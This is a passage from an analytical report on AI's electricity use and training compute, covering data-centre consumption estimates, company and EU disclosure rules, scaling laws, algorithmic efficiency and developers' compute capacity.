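The study ran from May 2024 to April 2025. Weighting the laboratory's figures for 2024 and 2025 by the number of months in each gives about 206 TWh for that period, which widens the gap. Most of the gap disappears when the comparison covers the same types of facility. The laboratory counts every kind of data centre, including small ones that companies run for themselves. Guidi and colleagues use an IEA figure that hyperscale sites consume about 60 per cent of US data-centre electricity, which would be 124 of the 206 TWh.

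The 272 sites that the study dropped could explain the remaining 42 TWh. If they were as large and as busy as the others, the study's total would rise to 137 TWh, slightly more than needed to close the gap. The total would be about 113 TWh with a load factor of 0.48 and about 165 TWh with 0.70, and the two estimates would match at about 0.52. However, some of the dropped sites may be smaller or unfinished, so this shows only that the estimates are compatible.

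On-site generation probably explains little of the gap. The study leaves out power plants at data centres, which affects its emissions estimate because it assigns each site the fuel mix of its regional grid. But it calculates electricity use from each site's capacity, regardless of the power source, so the total would miss on-site generation only if the listed capacity covered just the grid connection. Techstrong IT's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026) puts announced on-site generation for US data centres at about 90 GW, of which only about 2 GW is operating. Running continuously, 2 GW would supply 17.5 TWh a year.

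The two estimates are also not fully independent. The study's central load factor comes partly from modelling by Newkirk and colleagues, who used the Berkeley laboratory's parameters, and Newkirk is an author of the laboratory's update. Agreement between the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sets of measurements would be. Outsiders cannot easily check either estimate, because the list of sites and much of the shipment data are commercial products.

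### Reading meters and connection requests

Electricity sales are the only one of these sources that measures consumption directly. They work well in Ireland, where the statistics office publishes metered consumption by data centres. Data centres there used 7,663 GWh in 2025, or 23 per cent of the national total, according to Techstrong IT. Sales figures still miss some consumption. Someone has to decide which customers are data centres, and a server room in an office block will usually look like any other commercial customer. A utility's meter also misses electricity that a site generates for itself.

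The second problem may grow in the United States. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a Cleanview finding that a third of planned data centres would use behind-the-meter generation. The planned annual federal survey of operators could fill part of this gap.

Forecasters also use connection requests, which developers file with a utility or grid operator when they want power for a new site. These have the opposite bias. The queue at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, held requests for 474 GW of new load in August 2026, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. If all those data centres opened and used half the requested capacity on average, they would consume about 1,870 TWh a year, nearly three times what the Berkeley laboratory projects for all US data centres in 2030.

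Developers can apply for more sites than they will build on, and the IEA notes that they often request a larger connection than they need at first because they fill buildings with servers gradually. Planned capacity in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand that local grids can support. The agency concludes that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". Grid connection queues show where developers want to build, but forecasters have to discount them heavily and haven't agreed on how much.

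### Gigawatts of capacity and terawatt-hours of use

News reports usually give a data centre's size in megawatts or gigawatts, which can refer to any of four quantities. Rated capacity is the maximum load that the equipment or building is designed to handle. Contracted capacity is the power the operator has reserved from the grid, including a safety margin and room for later expansion. Peak draw is the most power the site actually uses at any moment, and average draw is its annual consumption divided by the 8,760 hours in a year.

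Even rated capacity is ambiguous, because it can refer to the whole site or only to the IT load. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, gives the example of a 10 MW data centre that uses about 80 GWh a year. If the 10 MW covers the whole site, the centre draws 91 per cent of its capacity on average, well above any load factor in the Harvard-led study. If it covers only the IT load and the PUE is 1.45, the whole site can draw 14.5 MW, and the centre draws a more typical 63 per cent of that on average.

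Peak draw is normally below rated capacity because servers rarely reach the maximum on their data sheets. In the modelling that Guidi and colleagues cite, a conventional data centre averages 48 per cent of its capacity if its designers planned for the servers' rated power, and 58 per cent if they planned for the highest power measured in practice. These figures imply that the measured maximum is about 83 per cent of the rated one. Sites that train AI average 62 and 75 per cent on the same two bases.

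Average draw is lower still, because servers are sometimes idle and cooling equipment is sized for the hottest days. The IEA reports that server load at AI data centres repeatedly changes by more than half of rated capacity within a second. An annual average doesn't show these swings, but the operator needs equipment that can carry the highest load, or batteries to smooth it.

Grid connections include a further margin for backup and maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about half of their connection capacity on average, though they say this is poorly documented. On that basis, 649 TWh in 2030 would require 148 GW of connections. Their 782 TWh scenario would require the same 148 GW, because it has the same equipment, used more heavily. Officials therefore could not tell which scenario had occurred from connection capacity alone, even if they knew it exactly.

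The ratio is similar worldwide. According to TRT Haber, the IEA puts current data centre capacity at 120 GW, which would use about 1,050 TWh if it ran at full load all year. The 485 TWh used in 2025 is 46 per cent of that. If consumption grew by 17 per cent in 2026, as it did in 2025, the share would be 54 per cent.

Confusing capacity with consumption can more than double an estimate. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that the grid supplied about 64.4 GW to US data centres in 2025. Drawn continuously for a year, that would be 564 TWh, compared with the 234 TWh that the laboratory's growth rate implies. Unlike the laboratory, S&P Global includes cryptocurrency mining, but the 64.4 GW figure is probably closer to capacity than to average use.

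A site's PUE can look excellent while much of its hardware is idle, because the electricity that idle servers use still counts as IT energy. In the earlier example, an inference server that is busy 20 per cent of the time uses half of its electricity while idle. National averages can also mislead, because they can fall without any building becoming more efficient. The laboratory estimates that the US average improved from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, mainly because more of the work moved to efficient AI facilities, which average 1.145.

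### Separating AI from other computing

Researchers can separate AI by type of server or by type of building, and the results are not interchangeable.

The Berkeley laboratory estimates AI's electricity use by type of server. It counts machines with GPUs or custom AI chips as AI servers, and adds an allowance for AI servers that have only ordinary processors. By this definition, AI servers are projected to use 55 per cent of US data-centre electricity in 2030, excluding their cooling and power losses. Adding those losses, using the laboratory's PUE for AI facilities, raises the share to about 62 per cent, still excluding network equipment.

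The IEA reports separate figures for data centres that focus on AI. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), projects that electricity use at these sites will triple between 2025 and 2030, while use at conventional ones will grow by 40 per cent. For the total to rise from 485 to 950 TWh at those rates, AI sites must have used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 35 per cent of the total. The November outlook projects that annual use at AI sites will rise by 350 TWh by 2030. If that is also a tripling, they started from 175 TWh, which is close to the estimate from the slides.

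Neither method measures what the chips are computing. A GPU can do work other than AI, an AI campus also contains ordinary servers, and some AI runs in buildings that nobody classes as AI sites. The laboratory's scenarios give AI servers between 53 and 59 per cent of US data-centre electricity in 2030. This range understates the uncertainty, because the scenarios vary the number and power of AI servers but keep the definition of AI and all other consumption fixed. Guidi and colleagues did not try to separate AI from other computing, because operators do not publish the mix of work at each site.

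The evidence for how AI's electricity use divides between training and inference is weaker still. The laboratory assumes, based on information from the market-research firm Omdia, that training accounted for about 35 per cent of AI servers' power draw in 2024 and will account for about 20 per cent in 2030. It uses these shares only to calculate how busy the servers are.

A single training run is too small to detect in any of these totals. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run it has identified, used 310 GWh. That is about 0.13 per cent of the 234 TWh that the laboratory's figures imply for US data centres in 2025, so a 1 per cent error in that total would be more than seven times as large as the run.

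## What do AI companies disclose about the compute and energy of their models?

A single training run can't be identified in national electricity statistics, so outsiders depend on what its developer publishes. The developers that probably use the most compute publish almost nothing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they had disclosed about their flagship models of May 2025. Nine of its 100 indicators concern compute. They cover the number of operations used for the final training run and for development as a whole, the length of the run, the hardware, its supplier, how the company divides compute among its teams, and the energy, carbon and water that training used.

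| Compute indicators met, out of nine | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | IBM, Writer |
| 4 | DeepSeek |
| 2 | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 1 | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0 | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The companies with one point earned it by naming the supplier of their compute, which reveals little in the case of Google or Amazon because both are cloud providers themselves. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, gave figures for training compute and training energy. A developer that rents its machines may not know how much electricity they used, but that doesn't excuse the zeros, because Wan and colleagues awarded the point to companies that said they didn't know and named whoever held the information.

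DeepSeek got no point for the training compute of its R1 model, but outsiders can still work out the figure for V3.

In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP of compute and 570 to 760 MWh of electricity for its flagship model. The earlier conversion for H100s, 97 GWh per 10²⁶ FLOP, gives 582 MWh, which is within the reported range. This supports the conversion, unless AI21 Labs calculated its own figure in a similar way. The company disclosed neither number in 2025.

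Meta was the only big US technology company to disclose any environmental figure. It put the emissions from training Llama 4 at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the local grid, or zero after counting its clean power purchases. Neither figure measures the electricity used in training. Watershed (2026), which sells emissions-accounting software, finds that the carbon intensity of electricity varies more than fivefold between US grid regions, so the same emissions can come from very different amounts of electricity.

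In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This drop exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the researchers changed many indicators and made several stricter. However, the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent.

The index predates the models of 2026, but press reports suggest that the leading developers still disclose little. Rambler's *Ущерб экологии от работы ИИ-компаний назвали колоссальным*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg article from August 2026, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX publish neither emissions data nor sustainability reports. Anthropic's stock-market filings, which run to hundreds of pages, discuss climate change mostly as a risk to its business, according to Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI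 are locking in fossil fuels*. Google and Microsoft do publish company-wide emissions, but Eric Masanet, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace (*How much is AI contributing to climate change?*, 2026) that few if any such reports in the industry list AI separately.

California now requires companies that do business there and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The first filings were due on 10 November 2026, and the state will publish them in early February, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces human rights complaint over climate emissions*. These filings will probably include the first official emissions totals for OpenAI and Anthropic. But a federal appeals court struck down a requirement, due to begin next year, to report emissions from suppliers. A developer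 that rents its computing may therefore leave out most of the electricity its models use, which would normally appear in the cloud provider's report.

### Google's figure for a median prompt

Google has published a detailed energy figure for using a model. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), a paper by its staff, put the median text prompt in its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory that support them for 0.06, machines kept idle in reserve for 0.02, and cooling and other overhead for 0.02. A narrower method already in use gave 0.10 Wh. That is less than the fuller method's figure for the AI chips alone, so the two methods must also differ in how they measure the chips.

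Google's figure is better than most because it includes idle machines and overhead, but it leaves out training and prompts for images or video. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026) add in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* that Google did not say how many prompts it handles or what a representative prompt looks like.

A median also does not show how much electricity the most demanding requests use. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and each extra token adds computation. In tests by the AI Energy Score project, which Ebert and colleagues cite, reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models without that ability. Some used 150 to 700 times as much as the model they were built on.

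Agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, can use far more electricity than a chat. VTC News' *Chatbot AI nào phát thải lớn nhất?*, a Vietnamese report from November 2026, gives outside estimates by the Sustainable AI Group for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By these estimates, an ordinary chat uses about 2.8 Wh, and a task of one to two hours, such as reading documents, editing them and checking the result, uses 76.2 Wh. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment on the estimates.

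Suppose that 95 of every 100 requests to a service use 0.24 Wh each and the other five are agent tasks that use 76 Wh each. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is about 4 Wh because the agent tasks account for 94 per cent of the electricity. Multiplying the median by the number of requests would therefore give only about one-seventeenth of the electricity used.

The same problem affects estimates for ChatGPT, which handles about 2.5 billion requests a day according to a figure that Ebert and colleagues cite. ChatGPT would use 0.2 TWh a year if each request took Google's median energy per prompt, and 16 TWh if each took 18 Wh, an outside estimate for a medium-length prompt to GPT-5. The true figure may well lie between the two, but OpenAI has published no energy figures for its reasoning models that would narrow the range.

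Outside estimates can be too high or too low. Watershed finds that tests run outside a company's live service can overstate the energy used for inference by a factor of 4 to 20, perhaps because a test machine serves far fewer users at once. The press was still quoting Google's figure of 0.24 Wh in November 2026, although the models and how people used them had changed considerably by then.

### Mistral's life-cycle analysis

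In 2025, the French developer Mistral AI reported a broader set of environmental impacts. Its *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* gives 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water for the Large 2 model, and also measures the minerals consumed. For a 400-token answer from the Le Chat assistant, it gives 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water, excluding the user's own device. Two environmental consultancies reviewed the study, according to the software blogger Willison, who quotes the company.

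The analysis covers the building of data centres and the manufacture of servers, which Google's energy figure does not. Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked on it, says hardware accounts for a significant share of the footprint, but that this share is hard to measure precisely without more data from suppliers such as Nvidia. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that developing and using the model accounted for 85.5 per cent of the emissions and 91 per cent of the water.

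It is unclear what the 20,400 tonnes cover. Mistral calls them the footprint of training Large 2, but also says that the model generated them "after 18 months of usage" up to January 2025. *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* attributes them to training alone, while TechSpot describes them as the total after 18 months of operation. The 18-month period is also puzzling, because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before January 2025.

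If the figure refers to training alone, the amount it adds to each answer's emissions depends on how much people used the model. It would add about 20 grams to the 1.14 grams per answer if the model gave a billion answers, but only 0.2 grams if it gave 100 billion. Watershed says that lifetime usage is the largest source of uncertainty in assigning training emissions to users, and that no frontier provider discloses it.

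Mistral's headline figures do not include electricity use. Readers cannot calculate it from the carbon total without knowing where the computing took place and how much of the carbon came from manufacturing. Mistral's zero in the transparency index applies to a later model, Medium 3, so it does not contradict these disclosures.

### The EU's confidential file

Ebert and colleagues reviewed the rules in eleven jurisdictions and found that only the EU had binding requirements to disclose the energy use of AI models. Governments elsewhere mostly regulate data centers rather than models. None of the eleven requires companies to publish the energy used for inference.

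Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computation used for training, the training time and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. Officials could not use that estimate to check the compute figure, because the estimate is derived from it.

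A voluntary code of practice from the European Commission (2025) commits its signatories to keeping this documentation up to date. Most major AI companies have signed it. The accompanying *Model Documentation Form* sets out different levels of detail for the EU's AI Office and for national authorities:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude only |
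| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months |
| Training energy | MWh, to two significant figures | The same |
| Inference | FLOP for a stated task on stated hardware | The same |

Under the code, neither the public nor companies that build products on the model have a right to these figures. The AI Office receives them only on request. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for what it strictly needs. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep the figures confidential.

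A complete form would still be valuable to the AI Office because the FLOP, chip-days and MWh must be consistent with each other, so a developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to adjust all three. The form's sample entries, which are only meant to show the format, are not consistent. They list 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from 200,000 chip-days on H100s and 400,000 on the older A100s. Given the chips' peak speeds (about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the A100), that implies a utilisation of 86 per cent, far above the usual range. The sample energy figure, 100 MWh, is less than 2 per cent of what the H100s alone would use at 1.4 kilowatts each.

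The energy entry has several weaknesses. Providers may write "N/A" if a hardware or cloud company withholds critical information, though they must say what is missing. Until the Commission adopts a common method, providers also choose their own, so one might include cooling while another leaves it out. They describe their method in a recommended 100 words. By May 2026 the Commission had closed a consultation on how to measure the energy used in training and inference, and on a possible energy label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

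The inference entry is weaker still, because it covers only the computation for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and not the electricity used or the number of tasks that users run. Ebert and colleagues doubt that the Act provides a legal basis for even this entry, because the relevant provision concerns how a model is developed. A company that disagrees with the code can leave it and show compliance with the Act in another way.

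### Trade secrets and security

Companies gave Wan and colleagues various reasons for declining to take part in the transparency index. One said it was not an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit a company with enterprise customers, and a third that its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues suspect that competition explains much of the failure to disclose compute, because companies may see their investment in it as an advantage over rivals.

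Ebert and colleagues argue that trade-secret protection does not apply to the disclosures they want, which include energy per query and the regions where computing takes place. Energy per query depends on the model's design, how many requests the chips process together, how often the system reuses a stored answer, the cooling and many other factors. They argue that a rival could not work back from the energy figure to any one of these.

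Ebert and colleagues are probably right about the reverse engineering, but their conclusion goes too far. Information can be a trade secret simply because it is valuable while competitors lack it. They also want companies to publish how many queries they handle, which would show competitors the demand for a product even if it revealed nothing about the engineering. They acknowledge that companies may consider this commercially sensitive.

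The argument for secrecy is stronger for training compute. If a rival knew a model's total training FLOP and could estimate its number of active parameters from its speed and price, it could calculate roughly how much data the developer used. IBM and Writer published everything on the compute list, but they do not compete at the frontier, so their openness is weak evidence that disclosure would not harm OpenAI. DeepSeek is a better counterexample because it disclosed its chips and chip-hours while competing with much larger companies.

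Security is a good reason to keep some details private, such as the exact location and layout of a training cluster, which could help a thief or saboteur. Total compute in FLOP or energy in MWh would not help them, although it might give a rival government a better idea of what it would take to build a similar model. Ebert and colleagues propose publishing cloud regions, which are broad enough to hide individual buildings.

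Confidential reporting answers most of these objections when the information is for a safety regulator, who needs precise figures but does not need to publish them. However, independent researchers cannot check the figures for mistakes, and governments outside the EU do not see them. Confidential reporting also does little for energy forecasters or for customers who want to choose an efficient model. Ebert and colleagues propose that companies publish each AI system's annual energy use, along with query volumes and the spread of energy per query so that others can check the total. A company that objected to publishing the supporting data could give it to an auditor instead, though the public would then have to trust the auditor.

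Developers could also publish training compute in as much detail as the EU form gives national authorities. A figure rounded to the nearest power of ten is within a factor of about three of the true value, which is as precise as Epoch AI's best grade for its own estimates. Many models of 2026 have no public estimate, so this would be a large improvement, and it would reveal little to competitors. Regulators would still need the exact figure, because a rounded one is too coarse to show whether a model close to a legal threshold has crossed it.

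## What do compute and electricity use reveal about progress in AI?

Even if developers published the exact training compute of their models, it would only measure how much computation went into training them. Scaling laws link training compute closely to a model's average error, but much more loosely to what the model can do.

### How compute lowers a model's error

Developers call the average error the loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

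loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Their sum is the reducible loss.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should increase both in roughly equal proportion as its budget grows. With the best split, both terms fall at the same rate:

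reducible loss ∝ compute^(−αβ/(α+β))

Their exponents, 0.339 for α and 0.285 for β, give a combined exponent of −0.155, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30 per cent (10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70). *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give a cut of 34 per cent.

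The effect on the total loss is much smaller. By the corrected formula, the best model for 10²⁵ FLOP has a loss of 1.91, of which only 0.09 is reducible. With 10²⁶ FLOP the loss falls to 1.88, so the typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rises from 14.8 to 15.3 per cent. These figures are extrapolations, because the largest models in the experiments had about 16 billion parameters, whereas the best model for 10²⁵ FLOP would have about 300 billion.

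A compute figure alone can also mislead, because under the formula the same compute can train a large model on less data or a smaller model on more. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

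### Why lower loss does not translate directly into a skill

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens depend little on any given skill, so a model could become much better at arithmetic with hardly any change in its loss. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute.

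Some researchers argue that such jumps come from the way people score the tests. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its accuracy on each step from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent raises its success rate on the whole task from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. Someone who scored only whole tasks would therefore see a new ability appear, even though the model had improved steadily on the individual steps.

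The law journal article argues that the all-or-nothing score is still often the one that matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. That seems right for a regulator, who needs to know whether a model can carry out a complete cyberattack, but scoring the individual steps might give earlier warning. On some tasks, larger models do worse. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this "inverse scaling" among the complications of the scaling laws.

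Scores on broad tests follow compute more closely. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that scores rose with compute on two benchmarks, although newer models beat older ones that used the same compute. Many of the best models were missing because they had no compute estimate. Compute grew and training methods improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the higher scores.

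### Setting compute beside capability

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four to six, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

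Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. They assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty, reaching about 50 per cent when the two are equal. They then found the numbers that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark, but a single number cannot show that a model is strong at coding and weak at interpreting images.

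Ho and colleagues compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Each generation used one training recipe at several sizes. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 to a model's capability on the paper's original scale. The best models were improving by 0.55 a year on that scale.

The models with the most compute are often not the most capable. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best-performing models, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At the fivefold annual rate, the largest training runs would have grown about 56-fold over that period. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the original scale and o3 scores 2.51. Tripling the compute would explain only about 0.18 of that difference,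 or a fifth.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute, so anyone who ranked the two by compute would have wrongly expected GPT-4.5 to be the better model.

GPT-4.5 performed about as well as expected from its compute. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates that it used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Based on the Llama results, the expected gain from that increase was 0.39, and the actual gain was 0.49. GPT-5 then scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5, about a year's progress at the usual rate, and probably used less compute.

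Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning training, which it estimates can cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training, without spending more on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have required more time, experiments and training data while competitors were gaining ground. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst believes OpenAI was alarmed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-4.5 scored higher than that model on the combined scale, so an accurate overall score can hide a weakness that matters to customers.

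OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, that gives between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The comparison with GPT-5 could therefore be wrong, though other cases, such as o3, also show capability rising much faster than training compute.

Total research compute would have been a better guide here. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on it would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would soon exhaust the easy gains from reasoning training. Its list of large models contains no GPT-6 model, so outsiders cannot yet check that prediction.

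### How fast does the same capability get cheaper?

Chinchilla was more capable than Gopher with the same compute, which is an example of better algorithmic efficiency. Researchers usually measure gains in efficiency by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach a fixed level of capability, but their estimates vary widely.

The lowest of the main estimates, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 paper that Ho also led. It fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out a weakness in the statistical model, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. A critic calculated that correcting this could make the rate up to nine times slower.

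Ho and colleagues later reached about sixfold by using the capability scale and the formula

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the methods. The Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But k varied between Llama generations, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

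The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60-fold.

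The table shows how much compute a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take after three years at each rate. The last column shows how many days that computation would take on one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed in three years | H100-days |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10²⁵ | 290,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10,700 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² | 1,340 |
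| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 71 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, then after three years a developer would still need about 120 H100s for 90 days. If it fell 60-fold a year, one H100 could do the same work in 32 hours. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a legal threshold meant to catch that capability would have to fall just as fast.

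The last row is hard to believe. MIRI's author expected only about 20-fold for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200, and did not claim that the 60-fold rate would continue for three years. Trends fitted to a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed for that performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

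High estimates may also leave out the compute used for a distilled model's teacher. A developer that can use a teacher's outputs does save compute, but this saving does not show how little compute anyone could have used to reach that capability first. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

Some improvements also work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a figure of more than 20,000 times, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiments. If this estimate is roughly right, developers with little compute will benefit less from such improvements than the table suggests.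 According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the largest past advances also needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

Ho's own guess is about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two- to sixfold. The evidence supports an improvement of several times a year, but plans that need a more exact figure should use a range.

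Recent progress may also have sped up for reasons other than training compute. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI help with research explains about 80 per cent of the speed-up. This account of METR's estimate comes from Globaia, a website that tracks AI indicators.

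### Reasoning training and time to think

Reinforcement learning can add far more capability per operation than further pre-training. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a set of difficult science questions and 50 per cent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The two models differ by 0.51 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. Based on the Llama results, achieving that gain through pre-training alone would have taken about 20 times the compute.

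However, part of o1's gain comes from using more compute when it answers, because it writes out long chains of reasoning first. The advantage of reinforcement learning should also become easier to see in compute totals over time. When reinforcement learning used 1 per cent of a developer's training compute, tripling it added only 2 per cent to the total, but tripling it will double the total once it uses half.

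Inference compute also weakens the link, because it can change what a model does after training has ended. Ho and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens for thinking, so its score describes the model at that setting. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, generating 64,000 tokens takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, ignoring the attention arithmetic. That is 160 times as much as a 400-token reply takes, although the training compute is the same.

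What a model can do also depends on the software around it. Epoch AI notes that o3 scores considerably higher with tools than without, and that Claude Code makes an ordinary Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to other programs. A regulator could therefore know a model's exact training compute and still underestimate what a customer could do with the model a year later.

### What electricity adds

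Electricity use covers everything a developer's chips do, including the experiments and inference that a training-compute figure omits. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total power over several years. Epoch AI used those disclosures to estimate its computing capacity:

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 |
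| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 1.1 |

Power rose about tenfold in two years, while computing capacity rose about 17-fold because newer chips do more work per megawatt. Someone who tracked only electricity would have underestimated the growth in computing capacity by about 40%. The capacity figures depend on the power figures, so they do not independently confirm the power figures.

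In 2025 OpenAI's power use tripled, while GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Power use therefore reflected the company's growth better than the training compute of its flagship model did. But roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to inference, and its power use would also have risen if it had only gained more users.

National totals are even less informative about frontier training. Running OpenAI's 1.9 GW for a full year would use 16.6 TWh, or 3.4 per cent of the 485 TWh that the world's data centres used in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that users other than the frontier labs probably account for most AI compute, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the total. Data-centre electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025, while OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled. A national total mainly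 reflects how much companies are building and using data centres of every kind.

### Who could train a frontier model?

Capacity estimates show much more clearly who has the means to train a leading model. The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 and adds how long each developer would take to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using all its chips at 40 per cent utilisation.

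| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9 |
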